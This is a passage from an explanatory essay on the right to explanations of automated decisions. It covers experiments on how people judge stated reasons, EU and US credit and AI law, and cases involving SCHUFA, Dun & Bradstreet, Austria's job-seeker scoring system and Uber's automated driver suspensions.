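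Treating people with respect is valuable in itself, and a court can reasonably want to avoid hopeless appeals. But courts also discover their mistakes through appeals. If an explanation leads fewer people to appeal, it matters whether the appeals it prevents were hopeless or would have revealed a mistake.

Suppose a court rules against 100 people, 10 of them wrongly, and an appeal always corrects a wrong ruling. Without explanations, half of the people wrongly ruled against and half of the others appeal, which results in 50 appeals and 5 corrections. The table compares this with two kinds of explanation that each reduce the number of appeals to 40. The numbers are invented for illustration.

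| | Appeals against right rulings | Appeals against wrong rulings | Wrong rulings left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| Reassuring explanation | 36 | 4 | 6 |
| Revealing explanation | 32 | 8 | 2 |

The reassuring explanation makes everyone a fifth less likely to appeal, so one more mistake goes uncorrected. The revealing explanation helps people see whether they have a case, so the court corrects three more mistakes than before while hearing fewer appeals. Someone who counted only the appeals could not tell the two explanations apart. The Dublin researchers reported average intentions and did not compare right rulings with wrong ones, so their results fit either pattern.

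### Whether people notice a bad reason

People object to a reason that is openly unacceptable. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) describes a test with about 200 people who read about an AI system's hiring decisions. Some saw a discriminatory reason, some saw a reason based on the applicant's experience, and some saw none. Participants rated the decisions with the discriminatory reason as more unfair than the others. The type of reason accounted for about a third of the variation in their ratings, which is a large effect.

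Participants also rated the systems that gave reasons as more explainable than those that did not, whether or not the reason was discriminatory. Encouragingly, they could recognise that a system had given a reason and still condemn its decision, so giving a reason does not automatically make a decision acceptable.

But the researchers point out that real employers would avoid giving such a reason, because admitting to gender discrimination is illegal in the United States and many other countries. A biased employer would more likely cite the applicant's experience, and the experiment does not test whether people could tell that this was not the true reason.

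Dodge, Liao and co-authors found in *Explaining Models* (2019) that some styles of explanation are better at revealing fairness problems with a whole model, while others are better at revealing unequal treatment in particular cases. Yurrita and colleagues also describe research by Schoeffer and co-authors in which explanations of results made people feel better informed but led them to question the structure of the procedure. An organisation that wanted only approval might consider that a failure, even though the explanations had helped people find something worth questioning.

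People can also overlook an obvious weakness. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, found that people consider a robot judge less fair than a human one, though a hearing and an interpretable decision narrow the gap. The three researchers and two co-authors then tested whether human supervision would close it (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026). They asked 7,651 people in two experiments to assess decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. According to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, they also varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief.

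Even minimal human review eliminated the fairness gap among white and conservative participants, but only narrowed it among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a court makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate by having a person nominally supervise it.

The descriptions told participants how closely the judge had looked at the case, but this information had little effect on their ratings. This is a different failure from being unable to detect a false reason. A brief review can be adequate, since a judge may need only a minute to confirm an obvious recommendation, but brief reviews are generally a much weaker safeguard than thorough ones. A court that received equally good fairness ratings for both would have little reason to pay for thorough reviews.

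Together, the court experiments and the empty reason in the German letters suggest that people often respond to signs of a fair procedure, such as a reason, a rule or a human judge, without checking how much protection these provide. This can be a sensible shortcut when institutions are trustworthy, because nobody has time to investigate every official letter, but it also gives untrustworthy institutions an easy way to look better than they are. Binns and colleagues raised this concern in 2018, warning that an explanation style might increase people's sense of justice by exploiting cognitive biases. They measured perceptions of justice, not how faithfully the explanations described a model, and cautioned that unfaithful explanations would be no more than comforting stories.

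To find out whether a justification helps people judge a decision, researchers would have to vary the quality of the decision as well as the reason. They could take loan files in which they know whether the bank followed its rules, and give some applicants a justification and others none. A useful justification would make people more likely to accept the correct decisions and less likely to accept the incorrect ones. One that increased acceptance of both equally would be persuasive without helping people judge. The researchers could include some well-written justifications that omit the factor that decided the case, since the judges in Zhao and colleagues' research had such trouble spotting omissions.

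Such tests are still uncommon in the justice system. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of research on AI in that field, found that evaluations usually measure efficiency and how well a tool performs its task. They focus much less on fairness, or on whether people understand what happened to them and consider the procedure legitimate. The experiments on letters and rulings partly fill that gap by measuring how fair a decision seems. To test separately whether people understand a decision well enough to spot a mistake, a court could ask them to find one.

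## What laws and courts require

People readily accept weak reasons, so it matters which reasons the law requires organisations to give. EU law covers many kinds of automated decision. US federal law is older and narrower, and its most detailed rules cover credit. Most of these rules require organisations to explain how they reached a decision. They rarely require an organisation to tell the person affected why its criteria are right, but they also set standards that it may have to show a regulator or court it has met.

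### The dispute over the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, governs how organisations use personal data. Article 22 generally prohibits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

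Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles the person to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision. The GDPR mentions such an explanation only in recital 71, and recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that people had only a limited right to information about how a system works in general. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

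Górski describes a similar split among judges. An appeal court in Amsterdam required disclosure only of the weights that a system gave to factors across all cases, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court largely agreed. An advocate general, who advises the EU's highest court, wanted people to receive both the general weights and the reasons for their own result. The difference matters to a rejected borrower because a model may give income half of the total weight on average, even though credit history decided this borrower's case.

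### When a score is already a decision

In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its methods, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to intervene, so OQ went to court.

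In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the case was the EU court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

The Court was also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would have the relevant information but no duty to disclose it, while the bank would generally not have the information. Górski raised this problem of divided knowledge, and the ruling solves it for scores that effectively determine the result. It helps applicants less when a loan officer treats the score as one consideration among several.

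The case also involved a German rule that comes closer to requiring justification. Section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, as it then stood, let businesses use a score in deciding on a contract only if a scientifically recognised statistical method could show that the underlying data were relevant to the prediction. The score could not be based on addresses alone. A company therefore had to be able to defend its criteria, but only as predictors, and the section did not require it to send the applicant that defence. The German court seriously doubted whether the section was compatible with the GDPR, because the section regulated the use of scores and not their creation.

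### A telephone contract for ten euros a month

The dispute over Article 15 ended with a case about a mobile contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy. When CK asked the agency how it had reached this result, it sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good and said that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

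An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not told CK enough, but the agency sent nothing more, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK challenged the city's refusal in another court, which appointed an expert. The expert concluded that the agency should disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the year around her assessment, so that she could check the agency's answer.

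In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation". However complicated the system is, the organisation must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data in reaching the result, in a form that is concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the computation meets this standard.

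The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement of faithfulness. Muralidharan and Savulescu's second model, which generates arguments for a result without information about how the first model reached it, would not meet this requirement on its own. The Court applied the same principle in CK's case, requiring the agency to explain any difference between the assessment the operator received and the one the agency described to CK.

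The Court based the right mainly on people's ability to contest decisions, reasoning that they cannot effectively challenge a decision unless they understand the reasons for it. It also suggested that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation is easy to understand, but as Huang and Grote's examples show, it can leave out the one fact that would support a complaint. To serve the right's purpose, a national court should therefore ask whether the counterfactual helps the person contest the decision.

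People can find some errors without any explanation, because the GDPR separately entitles them to see the data an organisation holds about them. Huang and Grote's Aisha, for example, could find the bank's miscalculation by asking for her file. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes the explanation slightly more broadly than the corresponding passage of the judgment. According to the press release, people must be able to understand which of their data an organisation used and how.

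### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret excused it from telling CK anything more. Austrian law supported this position because it generally denied people access to their data when access would endanger a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that believes the required information contains a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when the information includes other people's personal data, as the expert's list of scores might.

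The company therefore cannot decide for itself that secrecy prevails. Staff of data protection authorities also have a duty of professional secrecy, which partly addresses companies' concerns about showing them a formula. But the applicant may never see the evidence that matters most. An authority with enough expertise could use the formula to check whether the company's explanation is true. Few applicants could do this even if they had the formula. If the authority lacks the staff or the interest to check, the applicant has little evidence to support a challenge.

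### The Consumer Credit Directive

A separate EU rule for consumer loans has applied since 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive covers creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing of personal data. Górski points out that this threshold is much lower than the GDPR's, which requires a decision based "solely" on automated processing. If a loan officer makes the final decision after looking at a score, the applicant does not have to prove that the officer relied strongly on it.

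The lender must give the consumer a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. Consumers can also express their point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. The wording requires the lender to explain and reconsider, but not to show that its criteria are right.

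Article 18(3) sets a standard for judging the criteria by requiring the lender to use relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. The information must also be "necessary and proportionate" to the nature, duration, value and risks of the credit. An applicant who learns that the model counted online friendships can argue that a lender should not use them, however well they predict repayment. This standard gives the applicant a much better basis for a complaint than the explanation alone, because using that information may breach the law.

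The directive applies to consumers through each country's implementing laws, so the details can differ. It excludes mortgages and most loans above €100,000.

### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

Article 86 of the AI Act applies beyond credit to the "high-risk" systems listed in Annex III, including those for hiring, education and public benefits, but not those used in critical infrastructure. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the European Commission's online version of the provision, the right applies when a deployer has made a decision based on the system's output and that decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

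The deployer then owes that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this duty covers decisions in which a human plays a real part. A rejected job applicant could ask what part a ranking system played even if a recruiter had read every application. The "main elements of the decision" could also include the recruiter's own grounds, which no analysis of the software would reveal. But the article does not require the deployer to defend those grounds or give the person a right to have the decision reviewed.

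In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation did not change Article 86 or the date that article took effect, 2 August 2026, but it postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For systems listed in Annex III, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. The AI Act Service Desk's timeline gives the same date.

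Without those rules, no system counts as high-risk, so Article 86 does not yet cover any decision. In *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation on its original proposal, the European Commission told officials from the member states that provisions such as Article 86 might already apply but would "not yet have practical effect". The same reasoning holds for the final law, which changed parts of the proposal but still delayed the classification rules. Although the right to an explanation is formally in force, people cannot use it for another year.

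Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could introduce a hiring system in November 2027, keep its design, and remain outside Article 86 indefinitely. It might argue that retraining the system on new data does not change the design. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

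Article 86 also applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. Górski concludes that it is irrelevant to credit scoring. That is broadly correct for an ordinary consumer loan, but the words "to the extent" allow Article 86 to apply where other laws do not provide the right. For example, a bank employee might refuse a mortgage after giving a credit score only moderate weight. The decision may not be automated enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply, and the Consumer Credit Directive excludes mortgages. Article 86 could give that applicant a right to an explanation once the classification rules apply.

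### Specific reasons in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has given rejected credit applicants in the United States a right to reasons. A lender that refuses credit must generally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must either give "specific reasons" or tell the applicant how to request them. The duty applies whether a person or a computer made the decision.

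Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state the principal reasons. The lender cannot just cite internal policy or tell applicants that they failed to reach the required score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, so US law has its own faithfulness requirement. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

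Under the same commentary, the lender owes an explanation but not a justification. It does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose that, even if the applicant cannot see what the car has to do with repaying a loan. In Selbst and Barocas's terms, the notice makes the decision less inscrutable but can leave it nonintuitive. The notice can still help to expose discrimination on grounds the Act prohibits, such as race, religion and sex.

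The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees much consumer lending, explained in two circulars how these rules apply to complex models. In 2022 it advised that a lender may not use a model too complex for the lender to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. In 2023 it added that lenders may not tick the closest item on the bureau's sample form when the true reason is something else. For example, if a lender relied on details of a customer's spending, citing "purchasing history" might not be specific enough.

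The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Lenders lost a clear official statement about opaque models, and the withdrawal suggested that the bureau would pursue the issue less. But the circulars had only interpreted an existing duty. The Act still requires specific reasons, and Regulation B still does not allow lenders to cite only a score, so a lender that cannot tell why its model refused someone still cannot send a lawful notice.

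### Colorado and the United Kingdom

Colorado is adding rights that federal credit law lacks. Its SB 26-189, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, covers automated decision-making technology and includes rights to disclosure and human review. How useful these rights are will depend largely on the detailed rules. The Colorado Department of Law published an interim draft of those rules on 6 October 2026.

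Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment that Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, made on the draft. Thornhill gives the example of a job applicant who learns that an employer considered "employment information", which gives the applicant little to act on. If the employer instead disclosed that it had counted four months of relevant experience and required twelve, the applicant could dispute the record, the requirement or how the employer applied it.

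Thornhill also asks for both the factors that produced the system's output and the institution's reasons for acting on it. The institution's reasons would bring the notice closer to a justification, because an employer would have to say why a low score led it to reject the applicant. Thornhill would also require records, made at the time, of what a human reviewer actually considered. That would make it harder for an organisation to pass off a nominal check as a real review, a practice Chen and colleagues call human-washing. The Department of Law has not adopted these proposals.

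In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for an AI bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses and strong sanctions for violations of human rights. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, describes the existing rules as "patchy and confused". The committee warns that people often do not know that AI has affected them or why a system produced its result, which makes it harder for them to get a remedy.

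The committee is particularly concerned that developers can pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful and less able to prevent harm. Its recommendations are not binding, and the government had two months to respond. EU law mostly places the duty to explain on whoever makes the decision, except where a credit agency's score effectively determines the decision. The applicant therefore has one obvious organisation to ask, but a small employer may not be able to explain the decisions of a system it bought. Requiring developers to supply the necessary facts would help, as long as the employer still had to defend its own use of them.

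### Górski's case for legal justification

Górski thinks that a right to a technical explanation can result in "regulatory fiction", in which the bank formally complies but the applicant learns nothing useful. Górski argues that methods such as LIME and SHAP arose from developers' need to find faults and improve models, while consumers need knowledge that helps them act and protect their interests. Neither the raw results of these methods nor a bare statement that the bank used AI provides that knowledge.

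Górski supports this with earlier research on lawyers. When researchers showed lawyers texts in which an explanation method had highlighted the most influential passages, they were unsure how to interpret them. Tax lawyers found such explanations quite unlike the facts, evidence and chains of argument they normally work with. A rejected borrower is unlikely to understand these explanations better than trained lawyers do.

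Górski therefore argues that the right to an explanation should include a legal justification. The bank would set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and connect them to the result with a logical argument. Górski compares this with how people already treat judges. Intuition or bias may influence a judge's ruling, but the parties receive reasons based on law, and nobody expects an account of the judge's brain activity.

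Some official guidance supports this reading. Guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, recommend telling people why certain categories of data are considered pertinent and why a profile is relevant to the decision. An applicant could dispute these reasons for the criteria. According to Górski, Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification for a decision that involved automated processing.

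The wording of the statutes gives weaker support to a duty to justify decisions. Górski argues that the Consumer Credit Directive must require more than a technical account because it mentions the "significance" and "effects" of the processing as well as its logic. But those terms most naturally refer to the difference a score made to the decision, which a bank could describe fully without giving any reason to think the decision was right.

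Górski's most persuasive argument is that the right is meant to let consumers challenge decisions, which they can do only if they have arguments to use. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly in *Dun & Bradstreet*, a case Górski does not discuss, and agreed that sending someone a formula is not enough. It also cited the same guidelines, under which organisations should find simple ways to convey the rationale or criteria behind a decision. The ruling removes much of the danger Górski describes, since a bank can no longer comply by sending a table of SHAP values that the applicant cannot understand.

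Yet the Court asked for the principles that the organisation applied, not for a legal justification, and an organisation can state a principle without defending it. A bank that discloses its 45% debt limit tells the applicant which rule it followed, but not why the limit is 45% rather than 50%. The Court's emphasis on what was "actually applied" also fits poorly with the comparison to judges. A bank's letter that made a sound legal case for a refusal but omitted the deciding factor might meet Górski's description of a justification, but it would not meet the Court's standard.

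The same problem affects Górski's suggestion that language models could write the justifications. Górski recognises that these models invent facts and would add logical rules based on experts' knowledge of the scoring system. Those rules might prevent obvious errors, but the bank would still have to check that each letter described the decision it had actually made.

Under existing law, organisations mostly justify a decision when somebody challenges it. The explanation gives the applicant the facts, and other rules supply the standards, such as the requirement to use relevant financial information or the ban on discrimination. The GDPR also requires organisations to be able to show that they process data lawfully, fairly and accurately. A regulator can hold a bank to that duty even if the bank never mentioned it to the applicant. Górski's proposal would put more of the bank's case in the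 first letter, which would help people who cannot afford a lawyer to work out which standard the bank may have broken. That is a good reason to change the law, but the current texts do not clearly require banks to include this in the letter.

### One refused loan in two places

Suppose the applicant with a monthly income of 900, a stable job and two recent defaults seeks an ordinary consumer loan in December 2026. The bank's own model estimates the risk of default at 0.8, and the bank refuses automatically. The table compares what the applicant could demand in an EU country that has implemented the new directive and under US federal law.

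| What the applicant wants | In the EU | In the US |
|---|---|---|
| The grounds for the refusal | An explanation of the assessment and the principles applied, on request | The specific principal reasons, or notice of how to request them |
| What would have changed the result | Possibly, if the bank or a court chooses this form of explanation | No right |
| The data behind the decision | Access to personal data and correction of errors | A free copy of any credit report the bank relied on, and a right to dispute errors in it |
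| Reconsideration by a person | Yes | No general right |
| The formula and weights | Not normally, though an authority or court can inspect them and order disclosure | No right under the credit rules |
| A defence of the threshold | No clear right | No right |

The American applicant has one practical advantage, because the bank must contact the applicant first. Its letter might list "delinquent past or present credit obligations" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", and the applicant would know roughly what to work on. The European applicant may have to ask for the explanation, and the GDPR normally gives the bank a month to answer. But the answer must be detailed enough for the applicant to challenge the decision.

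If the defaults on record are somebody else's, both applicants have a good chance of finding out. The American can get the credit report and dispute the entries, and the European can ask for the data and have them corrected. But only the European can then insist that the bank review its decision, while the American may have to apply again.

The difference is greater if the defaults are real and came from a short illness. The European applicant can explain this to a person at the bank and ask for a new decision, although the reviewer can still refuse. The American applicant can make the same request, but federal credit law does not require anyone to reconsider the application. If Colorado's act covers the loan, an applicant there could have a right to human review from January 2027.

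Suppose the model also used the applicant's postcode. If the postcode was a principal reason, the American bank must disclose it but need not explain why it matters. The applicant could use the disclosure as evidence in a discrimination claim. The European applicant could make a similar claim, and could also argue under Article 18(3) that a postcode is not relevant information about a person's finances. The bank would then have to defend its use of postcodes under the legal standard of relevance.

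If the applicant instead asks why the bank set its risk threshold where it did and not slightly higher, neither European nor American law clearly requires an answer. The European bank must disclose the threshold if that is needed to explain the decision, but the American bank may not have to disclose it even then.

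## Explanations given by systems in use

The bank has no clear duty to defend its threshold. Austria's Public Employment Service (AMS) publicly defended the criteria of the scoring system for which Kolářová and Schmude designed their information sheets. It announced in October 2018 that it would use a statistical model to rate job seekers' prospects and spend most of its training money on those rated in the middle.

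### The Austrian score

A judgment by the country's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), listed the ten kinds of data the model used. They included age group, gender, citizenship, education, health impairments, care obligations, work history and the state of the regional labour market. According to *Information That Matters* (2024), the model distinguished only three age groups and three levels of education, and recorded whether a person had been in work for at least 75% of the past four years. It had no data on motivation, debts, addiction or housing.

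The AMS sorted people into three groups, which Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, describe as follows.

| Group | Predicted chance of work | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High | Above 66% for at least 3 months' work in the next 7 months | Less, because they would probably find work anyway |
| Medium | Everyone else | Most of the money for training and similar programmes |
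| Low | Below 25% for at least 6 months' work in the next 2 years | Less from the AMS, with supervision by an outside organisation |

The AMS favoured the medium group because, in its experience, expensive programmes did little to improve the chances of the other two groups. The low group would have lost less than the table suggests. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that people in it could still use 90–95% of the support measures, but not costly specialised training.

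The AMS told its advisers to discuss job seekers' calculated chances with them in an in-person interview and to record any disagreement. Advisers could read a computer-generated explanation of each classification and ask a colleague to check whether it was plausible, and every office had an ombudsman for complaints. These instructions are well documented, but they do not establish what advisers said to people during the trial that began in November 2018.

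The public learned more from Synthesis, the company that built the model, which published a description of the model's variables and weights. In the example model, being a woman lowered the score by 0.14, and care obligations counted only for women. The head of the AMS replied that care obligations had hardly any effect on men's job prospects, and the agency said that the system captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. These replies give a reason to think the prediction is accurate, but they do not justify using it to decide who gets training.

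The weight for gender, which critics saw as discrimination, would have affected women differently depending on their predicted chances. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) points out that lower scores could in theory bring disadvantaged people more support. Suppose the weight makes a woman's predicted chance three percentage points lower than an otherwise identical man's. If his short-term chance is 68%, hers is 65%, so she moves from the high group to the medium group and gets more help. If his long-term chance is 27%, hers is 24%, so she drops into the low group and loses access to specialised training.

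Besides objecting to individual weights, Allhutter and colleagues argue that the system treats unemployment as a result of personal characteristics and leaves out its wider economic causes. Other critics complained that job seekers had no adequate way to correct a decision and that a low rating could stigmatise them. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) also see risks to data protection, transparency and fair procedure.

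### What would justify the three groups

An overall justification would have to start with the agency's aims, which partly conflict. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's judgment, the law requires the AMS to be economical and to offer suitable support to groups at particular risk of unemployment. Giving less to people with the worst prospects seems to breach the second duty. The AMS could answer that an outside organisation would serve them better than an expensive course, but it would need to show that this organisation gets results.

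It would also have to show that the score identifies the people whom training helps. The model predicts whether someone will find work, not how much a course would improve their chances. If a course raises one person's chance from 20% to 30% and another's from 50% to 55%, it does twice as much for the first, whom the AMS would have put in the low group. The hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied also predicted something other than what the hospital wanted to know. The agency may well have learned from experience whom its expensive programmes help, but the public would need to see the results for each group, and for different people within it.

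The AMS would also have to defend the limits of 66% and 25%. It could publish how many people would change groups if it moved each limit by five points, and what the change would cost. It would also have to explain why it accepted the weight for gender at the lower limit, where it takes support away from women. It could adopt a rule that nobody falls into the low group because of gender alone. The agency might reject that rule as too costly or unfair to men with the same prospects, but people could then argue about its reasons.

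### Five years in court

The legal dispute was mostly about other questions. In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority banned the system from January 2021, when the AMS had planned to make it compulsory. The authority argued that no law authorised this kind of profiling precisely enough. It also feared that advisers would sometimes rely on the score alone, and did not think internal guidelines would prevent this.

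A federal court overturned the ban in December 2020. Three years later, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled that judgment, two weeks after the EU's highest court ruled in the SCHUFA case that a score can itself be an automated decision. The federal court had to reconsider the case, and on 1 September 2025 it again decided for the AMS because it found that advisers had full authority to depart from the score, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). The data protection authority could still try an extraordinary appeal.

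The AMS won in court, but in autumn 2020 it had already deleted everything connected with the system and lost work worth about €2.5 million, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. The agency's head, Johannes Kopf, said it would not revive the project.

The court found that the AMS had trained its advisers to judge for themselves, that the software could not overwrite their corrections, and that offices monitored whether advisers simply accepted the scores. These precautions are sensible, but compulsory use never began, so nobody knows how often busy advisers would have overruled the system. The ruling leaves open whether the three groups were a good way to distribute support.

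The GDPR's strongest rights to information apply to decisions that a machine effectively makes. An agency that leaves decisions to its advisers therefore owes job seekers less information about their scores under those rules, even though the scores may still influence the advice they get.

### Uber's suspended drivers

Uber's software temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The Dutch data protection authority found that no human had taken part in these decisions, and in August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board posted the findings that October in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

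The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about automated decision-making. The European Data Protection Board's summary doesn't quote the messages drivers received, so it is unclear whether a suspended driver learned which trip or rating had caused the suspension. Uber has stopped the conduct and appealed, but no court has given a final ruling.

Uber disputes part of the account. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that the software that suspended drivers checked for unnecessary detours and for drivers who accepted trips they didn't mean to complete. Uber said that these suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers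 only one year and one reason for deactivation, and it doesn't show how many drivers lost income while temporarily suspended for suspected fraud.

In a Dutch lawsuit, the foundation WIE International goes further than the authority's findings. It alleges that Uber also breaks the ban on automated decisions when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides.

Uber was fined for letting software alone decide to suspend drivers, which would have broken the rule even if every suspended driver had cheated. A driver suspended for a detour around a closed road needs to know which trip looked suspicious, and needs someone at Uber to consider the closure. A driver with low ratings may instead complain that passengers mark some people down for their accent or race. To answer that, Uber would have to defend its use of ratings. Having a person check each deactivation would not be enough if that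 person saw only the same ratings.

### Reasons chosen from a list

Large online platforms explain far more decisions than Uber or the AMS. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to give users a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict a post, and to send a copy, without personal data, to a public database. An entry lists a legal or contractual ground and a category of violation, with a short account of the facts and whether the platform used automation.

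Amaury Trujillo and co-authors examined 353 million entries that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They found many inconsistencies between the entries and the platforms' own transparency reports, most of all for X. Rishabh Kaushal and co-authors analysed 131 million entries from November 2023 and concluded that the database's structure leaves platforms a lot of discretion over what they disclose. These studies cover the database's first months, and platforms may have improved since.

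Even a consistent entry can be vague. If a platform says a post broke its rules on hate speech, the user knows which rule to dispute but not which sentence broke it. A researcher knows less, because the database does not contain the post. Researchers could learn from the entries that one platform cites hate speech ten times as often as another, but they would have to see a sample of posts to judge whether either applies its rule properly.

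In the bulk data they report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, most US mortgage lenders give up to four reasons for each refusal, chosen from a short list that includes debt-to-income ratio, credit history, collateral and "other". Their letters to applicants can use similarly brief phrases, which may cite a low income without giving the figure the lender wants.

Standard reasons let a regulator count how often lenders cite debt when refusing people of different races, which it could not easily do with a million individually worded letters. But a regulator cannot tell from them whether the reason given was true. A lender that ticks "credit history" for every refusal will produce consistent data whether or not credit history was the cause. To check, an examiner would have to take a sample of refusals and run the lender's model on the same applications with a better credit history.

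### When the evidence belongs to a supplier

Organisations that buy a score often cannot give more detail than these lists do, which was one of the EU court's concerns in the SCHUFA case. People may therefore have to pursue two companies to find out about one decision. For example, the Austrian Datenschutzbehörde (2025) decided a complaint against both the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier.

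The AMS avoided the worst of this problem because its supplier published documentation and the agency answered questions from parliament, the ombudsmen and campaigners. An ordinary employer that subscribes to a hiring tool has less bargaining power. Before buying, it can still ask whether the supplier will provide the main factors behind each score, results for different groups, and an answer within a fixed time when an applicant complains. If the supplier refuses, the employer knows it will not be able to defend its decisions.

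Better documents from the supplier would still leave out the employer's reasons. The supplier can show that a test score predicts sales figures, but only the employer can explain why it cares more about sales than about how long people stay, and why it interviews nobody below a certain score.

### Reasons that help people cheat

Organisations also hold back detail because people might use it to game the system, which is a serious concern for fraud detection. If Uber announced that it flagged drivers whose trips were 20% longer than the recommended route, a dishonest driver could make every trip 19% longer to raise the fare without being flagged.

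Uber could tell a suspended driver that a trip on a certain day had covered nine kilometres instead of the expected six. An honest driver could then explain that a closed road had forced a detour, while a dishonest one would learn little about the general rule. A group of drivers might still work out the limit by comparing explanations, so Uber would need to change its checks occasionally or combine several signals.

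The risk of gaming is smaller when changing an input also changes what the organisation cares about. A borrower who pays off debts to meet a limit of 45% of income makes the loan safer. Most of the AMS's inputs, such as age and past employment, are hard to fake. A job seeker might hide a qualification to leave the high group and get more support, but the agency could check for that without keeping its criteria secret. Gaming is therefore a good reason to keep some detection rules confidential, but not to withhold a credit policy or the aims of a public programme.

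### Few complaints, slow remedies

In a survey that the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents were unaware of their right to human intervention in automated decisions, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Fewer people must use the right than know about it, because they also have to notice that the decision was automated, suspect a mistake and find the time to object.

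The Uber drivers succeeded through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, which brought a complaint for more than 170 of them in 2020 (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). CNIL, the French data protection authority, passed the investigation to its Dutch counterpart because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The drivers waited six years for the fine, and the money does not go to them. A Swiss group, PersonalData.io, is preparing a lawsuit to seek compensation.

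Regulators cannot take up every case at this length. PPC Land reports that the Netherlands imposed fines in only 0.03% of cases between 2018 and 2023, and that European authorities say complaints written partly with AI are straining their resources. AI could therefore make it easier for people to complain but harder for them to get an answer, because regulators would have more complaints to handle.

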